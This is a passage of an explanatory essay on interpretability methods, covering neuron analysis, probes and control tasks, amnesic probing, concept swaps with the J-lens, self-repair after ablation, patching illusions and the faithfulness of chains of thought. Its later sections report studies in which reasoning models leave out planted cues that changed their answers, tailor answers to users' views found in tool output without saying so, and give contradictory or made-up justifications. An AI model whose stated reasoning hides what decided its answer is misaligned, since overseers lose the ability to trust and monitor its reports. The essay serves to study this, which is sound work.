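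This is good evidence that neurons are useful units for locating a computation, but weaker evidence that each neuron stands for one concept. A neuron could respond to songs, dates and law and still belong to a small, accurate circuit for questions about songs, because those questions would never involve dates or law. The tidy account of the Dallas question also rests on 23 neurons that the researchers chose for their meaningful descriptions. The other 234 also contributed, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

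### What counts as having one meaning?

Part of the disagreement over neurons and features comes from the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies five tests that researchers use for it:

1. The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description covers its behaviour.
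4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Neuron 221 passes the first test on the Quora questions alone. The "starts with L" feature has a short description but doesn't detect the L in "lion". The features in *From Isolation to Entanglement* mostly respond to one concept, but many have more than one effect.

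The paper argues that a unit has to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, coherence among the inputs that activate a unit is evidence that it is monosemantic, but not proof, and a short description mainly makes the unit easier for people to understand.

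It seems right to put the causal condition first, because a unit's label can't explain an answer that the unit didn't affect. The other condition depends on what the researcher chooses to predict. The sentiment neuron may be a single variable for predicting whether a review will be favourable. But to predict what the reviewer will complain about, it would help to separate late deliveries from broken products, and the same neuron would no longer qualify.

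## If a concept can be read inside a model, is the model using it?

Researchers who use a probe begin with a concept, as Radford and colleagues did with sentiment. They run labelled texts through the model, save the internal states, and train the probe to predict the labels from those states. The model itself doesn't change. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b),$$

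where $h$ is the model's state at one token, $p$ gives each label a probability, and training sets $A$ and $b$.

If such a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows each word's part of speech and relies on it. A tiny network shows why the second half doesn't follow. The network stores its input $x$ in two places and then multiplies one of them by zero:

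$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

A probe on $h_2$ recovers $x$ perfectly, but no change to $h_2$ can affect $y$. A better probe wouldn't reveal this, because a probe receives only $h_2$, and the zero that stops $h_2$ from affecting $y$ is in the later weights.

### How much did the probe learn by itself?

A probe's high accuracy can also overstate how clearly the state encodes a property. If the state identifies each word, a large enough probe can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the model does nothing with grammar.

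Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "ran" might be labelled a determiner wherever it appeared. The labels in this control task were unrelated to English grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang then trained the same kinds of probe on the real and the random labels, using states from ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs.

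A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right. Its score on the real grammar labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could learn random labels nearly as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units cut the score on random labels to 80.6% and left the score on real labels at 97.2%.

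Comparing accuracy on real and random labels can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may come from making words easier to identify.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because a high score may show that the probe memorised a lot or that the model's state made memorising easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. It was the least selective probe in the comparison under Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that a state can't contain the answers to a random task.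 The objection seems right, since a state that identifies the word also determines its random label.

### Removing a property from the state

Even a probe that memorised nothing would show only that the state encodes a property. To test whether a model uses the property, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tried to erase it. The researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's final states, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

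Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
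| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing grammatical relations, which were harder to read, severely hurt it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance.

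In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, which makes the task unusually easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and removing random directions lowered it by 0.4, so the information may matter slightly. The test also covers only the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, with the information remaining in the state.

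The large drops in the table are less reliable than they look. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, leaving little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions with the original method did more harm than removing the property.

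They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average state of all the other labels to the average state of that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. After mean projection removed the detailed parts of speech, BERT predicted 65.4% of the words correctly, compared with 93.9% after an equally large random removal. For broad parts of speech, BERT predicted 86.9% correctly after mean projection and 90.2% after LEACE, compared with the 61.9% Elazar and colleagues had found.

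BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much of the original drop came from damage to the rest of the state. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary results are less open to the same criticism, because erasing the boundaries meant removing only 36 and 22 directions and left word prediction intact.

### Changing a spider into an ant

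Researchers learn more by replacing a concept than by erasing it, because they can predict which new answer the replacement should produce. Damage alone may stop a model from answering "8", but it is unlikely to make the model answer "6".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues replaced concepts with the help of the J-lens, which assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. To swap "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the state contained, and exchanged the amounts:

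$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr).$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, computes the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If a state has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new state has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 without writing "spider", but the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. After the swap, the top answer was 6.

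In another experiment, on planning, the model had to finish a couplet whose first line was "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed "coming" to "morning" as well as changing the rhyme, so the planned ending affected what the model wrote before it.

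Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 factual questions with this kind of hidden step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap put the predicted answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of the direction for "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap the numbers, even if the model never used the animal to work out the number. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the animal swap worked only because it carried the number with it, both swaps should work at the same depth. But the swap of the hidden concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

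A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping concepts produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Swaps failed more often when the original concept's direction was weak in the state, which makes sense because there was little to exchange. These failures could mean that the model did not use the concept, or that it stored the concept along another direction.

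Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for each hidden concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. Then they split the resulting direction into two parts. One part, a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, explained only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Yet swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, about as often as the ordinary J-lens swap. Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28% of the prompts, and on 6% when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values.

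Most of what this probe measured varied with the concept and would have helped a classifier, but had little effect on the answer. The control, which held the J-lens directions fixed, showed that when the remainder did have an effect, later layers had mostly turned it back into those directions.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the swap an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

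### "Spanish" in the readout, whether or not it matters

The swaps so far were on tasks where the researchers expected the hidden concept to matter. They also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language the text never named, and set several tasks on each passage. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
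| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, and the model still noticed it after the swap. Over eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often whichever task the model was doing. Someone looking only at the readout could not have told that "Spanish" mattered for naming an author but not for continuing the text.

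The model must have used some information about Spanish to continue in Spanish. The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still draw on the Spanish words through attention, bypassing the altered states. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation didn't depend on the "Spanish" direction at those tokens, but the model may still have represented the language in some other way.

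A second experiment found the opposite mismatch, in which the model used information that the lens did not show. The model had to continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in length, putting line breaks in about the right place. This requires some record of how many characters a line contains. But no numbers appeared in the lens readout during this task, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

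When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages. So the absence of a word is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, or even that it isn't using it.

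Gurnee and colleagues describe continuing a text and breaking lines as automatic tasks, and tasks such as naming an author as flexible. To support this distinction, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgments of sentiment. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on these directions. So the distinction reasonably describes the results, but a researcher with a new task still has to run the swap.

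### Do the swaps work on other models?

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is convinced by the evidence for a "working memory" of intermediate concepts and reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights.

The multilingual experiments replicated, and swapping a word the model was about to report had the expected effect, but weakly. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks the cause could be a mistake by the experimenters or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the hidden concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer's direction always worked better.

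That last finding matters because Gurnee and colleagues used the comparison between the two swaps to answer the objection about smuggled answers. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. This is plausible, but it means the Qwen result cannot rule out the objection. The best evidence that a model first finds the spider and then counts its legs still comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public.

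Other researchers have since made similar swaps work. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extended them to concepts that need more than one token. On five models, its swaps promoted the answer that fitted the new concept in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. Removing the old concept and adding the new one gave more clean swaps than doing either alone. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested a model that handles images and text by showing it a Canadian flag and asking for the country's capital and the region containing it. Changing only the directions related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica".

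Nanda expects the J-lens to give many false positives, through errors in the method or people misinterpreting the words. In the review, Nanda therefore recommends using it mainly to suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour, and less to confirm them. Nanda is also wary of experiments in which the model writes a long response after an intervention. If researchers remove the direction for a word, the model may simply become less likely to write that word, and the rest of the response may change because the word is missing.

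Nanda's own follow-up shows that the results can be hard to interpret. When Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed tokens that are Chinese for "what does it mean". Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers pushed its states away from those tokens' directions, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Only removing the directions had little effect. The stronger intervention may have reached a signal that the weaker one only partly removed, or it may have disrupted something else.

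### When removing a cause changes nothing

An ablation with no effect seems to prove that a component did not matter. Suppose a network computes

$$y = \max(a, b)$$

and both inputs are 1. Setting $a$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, and so does setting $b$ to 0. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither input matters, although $y$ depends on nothing else. Setting both to 0 reveals the dependence, as does setting $b$ to 0 first and then removing $a$. But a real model has so many components that nobody can test every combination.

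In this example both causes are present from the start. A model can also have a backup that does nothing until something goes wrong. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with a component $x$ that normally equals the input $u$:

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

The backup $f$ equals 0 when $x$ matches the input, and equals $u$ when it doesn't.

In the intact network, $x$ supplies the whole output and $f$ supplies nothing. If a researcher ablates $x$ by setting it to 0, $f$ becomes $u$ and the output stays the same. This result wrongly suggests that $x$ contributed nothing.

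They found something close to this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the leading answer, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

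Other researchers had suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Individual attention heads also show the effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads one at a time in several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, for example, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model's prediction improved after the ablation.

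Perhaps 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that pushes towards the same token as the rest of the model shortens that vector. Everything else is then divided by a smaller number and ends up larger, including the other components' contributions to that token.

These results make a failed ablation hard to interpret, but ablation is still useful. McGrath and colleagues point out that the repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still has some effect on the output. They also ask whether the original layer or the layers that replace it should count as responsible for the output. The original layer is the better choice for explaining why the model gave its answer on the original run, because the other layers compensate only after the ablation.

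Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

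Patrawala and colleagues think that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. A probe or lens could then detect a feature just before the model removes it. They also found that the next layer corrects a layer's contribution more strongly when that contribution is larger. This may be why researchers often have to amplify a feature enormously to change a model's behaviour.

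An intervention can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B for the opposites of words and swapped one word for another inside the model. Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens did not yet show either word. From layer 21, the model had already copied the information to later tokens, so changing it at its source made no difference. With "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap never worked at any layer, and the lens first ranked "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23, after the information had been copied. A researcher who tried only layer 25 could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word it was asked about.

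### When a patch works by the wrong route

Success can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output exactly as predicted without touching the information the model normally uses. A network with three internal numbers is enough to show how:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

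The first number is a copy of the input with zero output weight, as in the network at the start of this section. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if it changed. All variation in the output comes from the third.

Suppose the input is 1, so the state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher suspects that the direction halfway between the first two numbers carries the input, and patches in the value along that direction from a run with input 5. This adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

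The output is exactly what the network would have given for an input of 5, but this match is misleading evidence because the network's own signal is in the third number, which never changed. The patch took its value from the first number and changed the output through the second, a route that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway. In this example, a researcher could expose it by patching the first two numbers separately, since neither patch would change the output.

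In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and argue that the cases found in real models came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its patches. They still credit the examples with advancing the field. The three-number network shows that the mistake is possible, but the reply gives good reason not to assume it whenever a patch spreads over several components.

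The J-lens swaps only partly avoid this problem. The lens picks out directions along which small changes affect later words, so a J-lens direction cannot consist entirely of unused information. But changing it could still affect the output through a different route from the one the model normally uses. The experiment that held J-lens directions at their original values is better evidence on this point than the swaps alone, because it blocked an effect that the model's own layers had produced.

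Similarly, the layers where a model recalls a fact are not necessarily the best ones to edit to change that fact, though it seems natural to expect they would be. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the layers involved in recall. For example, a researcher adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model can no longer answer "Seattle", then restores the original state at one layer at a time and checks whether the answer returns.

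Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that the tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing weights in layers where tracing had not located it. This is less surprising given the three-number network, where a researcher can set the output to anything by writing to the second number, even though the third carries the information. A successful edit shows that a layer can override the model's answer, but the model may have been getting that answer from elsewhere.

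### More than one explanation can pass

Suppose a network says yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It contains four units, which detect "A but not B", "B but not A", "at least one" and "both". It calculates

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{A not B} + \text{B not A}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{at least one} - \text{both}),$$

where each unit is 1 or 0, and it says yes if the result is above 0.25. A researcher who keeps only the first two units finds that they reproduce every answer, and concludes that the network looks for one switch without the other. A colleague who keeps only the last two also gets every answer right, but concludes that the network counts the switches that are on and rules out two. Each can remove the other's units without changing a single answer.

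Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could match the same network under the field's usual causal tests. They suggest this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

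It does matter to someone who wants to know the network's reasons. In the example with the switches, removing all four units would show that the two researchers had each found half of the mechanism. This test works because their explanations involve different units. But Méloux and colleagues also found single circuits that fitted more than one interpretation, and removing units cannot show which interpretation of the same circuit is right.

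## Is a written chain of thought the reasoning behind the answer?

A chain of thought is already in words, whereas attention weights, layer states and neurons all need a readout that turns numbers into something a person can interpret. The chain of thought also goes back into the model as input, unlike a heat map or a ranked list of words, so the model continues from the same text that a person reads.

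A chain of thought can look like both part of a model's computation and an account of how the model reached its answer, but the account can be incomplete even when the text is part of the computation. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Writing "the third side is 13" helps it write "30" a few lines later, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues then imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model might copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The chain of thought would still include the earlier steps, but it would leave out what decided the answer.

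### The hint test

The usual way to check the testimony is to plant a cause that the experimenter knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of the chains in those cases mention the cue.

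Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, the cue changes 40 answers, and the chains of thought for 10 of those 40 answers mention the cue. The score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the cue didn't change their answers, so leaving it out of the chain is not a fault.

The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, and comparing the two runs gives good evidence that the cue affected the answer. But some switches will be due to chance, since an unsure model may change its answer to C after any change in wording. A high score is also less informative than a low one, because it shows only that the model mentions this cue. The rest of the chain could still be irrelevant or leave out other causes.

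Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the position. They gave detailed arguments for whichever answer the model had picked, even when that answer was wrong.

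Those models wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains before answering, but these chains can also leave out a cue that changed the answer. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

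### Newer models and stricter judges

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from two exam-style benchmarks. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth cue that only reordered the options. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the cue. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate.

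That may not be a big improvement on 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the cues were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains in different ways. One method accepted any chain that contained a phrase from a list, such as "the professor suggested", and passed the rest to a panel of three language models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to apply a stricter test, which was whether the chain presented the cue as a reason for the answer.

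| Cue | Phrase list and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A metadata tag lists this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

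In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the first method accepted the chain and Sonnet rejected it, while the opposite happened in only two. Many of these chains presumably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Such a chain reveals the outside influence but gives the wrong reason for the answer, so whether it counts as disclosure depends on which of these a reader wants to know. The choice of method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase list and panel, but seventh by Sonnet.

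Nearly all these cues pointed to wrong answers, which may make the models look more open about using cues than they usually are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models will usually mention cues that conflict with their own working but omit those that agree with it, which include most shortcuts in ordinary use.

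Many products show users only the final answer and hide or collapse the chain. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected to the cue. In 55.4% of the cases where models had followed a cue, such words appeared in the chain but not in the answer. They appeared in neither text in 11.8% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B followed a cue 819 times and never mentioned it in its answer. But the word lists include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long chain for other reasons, so the share of chains that mention the cue is probably lower than these figures suggest.

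In real use, a cue may arrive outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They included signs of the user's views, either in the message or in the output of a tool that the model had supposedly called. Some cues summarised the user's views and others were raw emails or browsing history. For answers that took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the chain stated a decision to tailor the answer.

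All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

The pattern is very consistent, but this design gives weaker evidence than the original hint test that the cue changed the answer. Only 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side. Every question came with cues for two opposing sides, so answers that ignored the cue could still match it up to half the time. If tool output has less effect on models' answers, some of the chains of thought that don't mention it may be accurate.

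### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

A critic could say that models omit a planted cue because nothing in ordinary text resembles it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without one in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two things swapped.

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs, even though the same hemisphere argument gives yes. In one of these chains, the model argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each chain looks reasonable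 alone, but no single rule produces both, so at least one of them leaves out something that affected the answer.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no on that whole type of question, and this lean pointed to the wrong answer on the version with lower accuracy. These conditions filter out most random mistakes.

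GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04% (two pairs). The last figure is consistent with the same model's 25% on the hint test because the hint test counts only cases where a known cause has already changed the answer, while this test counts every pair, including those where the model can simply recall the answers.

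Another possible explanation is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, and each chain accurately states the facts that led to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they point out that models often kept a film's release date in one version and altered it in the other, in whichever direction supported the usual answer. They also found with probes that the models partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the chain began, though that doesn't establish that the lean decided the answer.

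Sometimes a single chain of thought shows a mismatch between the written steps and the computation behind the answer. A model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then write "the hypotenuse length of 13" in the next step and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from computation that the text leaves out. On hard competition problems, Arcuschin and colleagues also found models jumping to a correct result by an argument that the same models, asked separately, classified as illogical.

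*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for unfaithful chains more generally, by changing details of ordinary prompts and checking which changes affect the response. Some of the chains it found gave a false cause. Others contained nothing false but omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the model's response from the chain.

### Editing the text

Hint tests and reversed questions check whether the chain of thought accurately reports how the model reached its answer. To test whether the chain is part of the computation, a researcher can change its text and see whether the answer changes. This is similar to patching a neuron, but easier because the researcher only has to edit text.

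In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. One question stated that 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its chain of thought to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%, the nearest option below it. The model followed the altered text even though the correct figure was still in the question.

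In a second test, they cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The table gives results for five of the tasks. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and 1 means they always did.

| Task | Effect of cutting the chain | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
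| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model gave a different answer without its chain more than 60% of the time. On easy science questions, the chain made almost no difference. The model probably already knew the easy answers, and the results for model size support this explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the larger model did. Whether the chain affects the answer therefore depends on what a model can do without it. The next section covers this question for tasks too long for a single pass.

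However, a model can rely on its chain of thought without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet editing it often changed the answer. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy by about five points.

Two further tests checked whether the chain helped for some reason other than its ordinary meaning. The researchers replaced it with a row of dots, which gave the model the same extra tokens to compute with but no content, and accuracy didn't improve. They also had another model reword the chain, in case the phrasing contained a hidden code, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. The ordinary meaning of the text was therefore what helped this model. Other researchers have since trained models that do benefit from filler, so the result doesn't apply to every model.

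If editing a chain of thought changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the text. But a chain with a piece missing may be unlike anything the model would write, so the change can also come from confusion. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, for the same reason that a failed ablation is. A model that has written "144 = 12 × 12" may still answer 12 after someone deletes the line, because it can also recall the square root directly. The line could still have contributed to the original answer. If someone inserts a mistake instead, the model may openly correct it while writing the rest of the chain, and the unchanged answer would then be a sign that it had used the text.

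Chains of thought can help people debug performance problems. If a model gets an algebra problem wrong and its chain has 20% where the question has 24%, the Huhulian example suggests that the misprint is very likely the cause. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the hint and editing tests that people shouldn't rely on chains of thought even for debugging such problems.

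### The account of 36 + 59

A chain of thought that does well on an editing test may still describe the computation incorrectly. Checking the description requires looking inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum 36 + 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how much each internal feature contributes to later features and to the output, and found the lookup features that were missing from the model's explanation about carrying digits.

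The model gave this account after it had answered, when asked how it had got the answer, so the account can't have helped to produce the answer. It was only testimony, not a chain of thought in the strict sense, though the case often appears in discussions of chain of thought. An editing test wouldn't work here, because changing the account couldn't change an answer that came before it.

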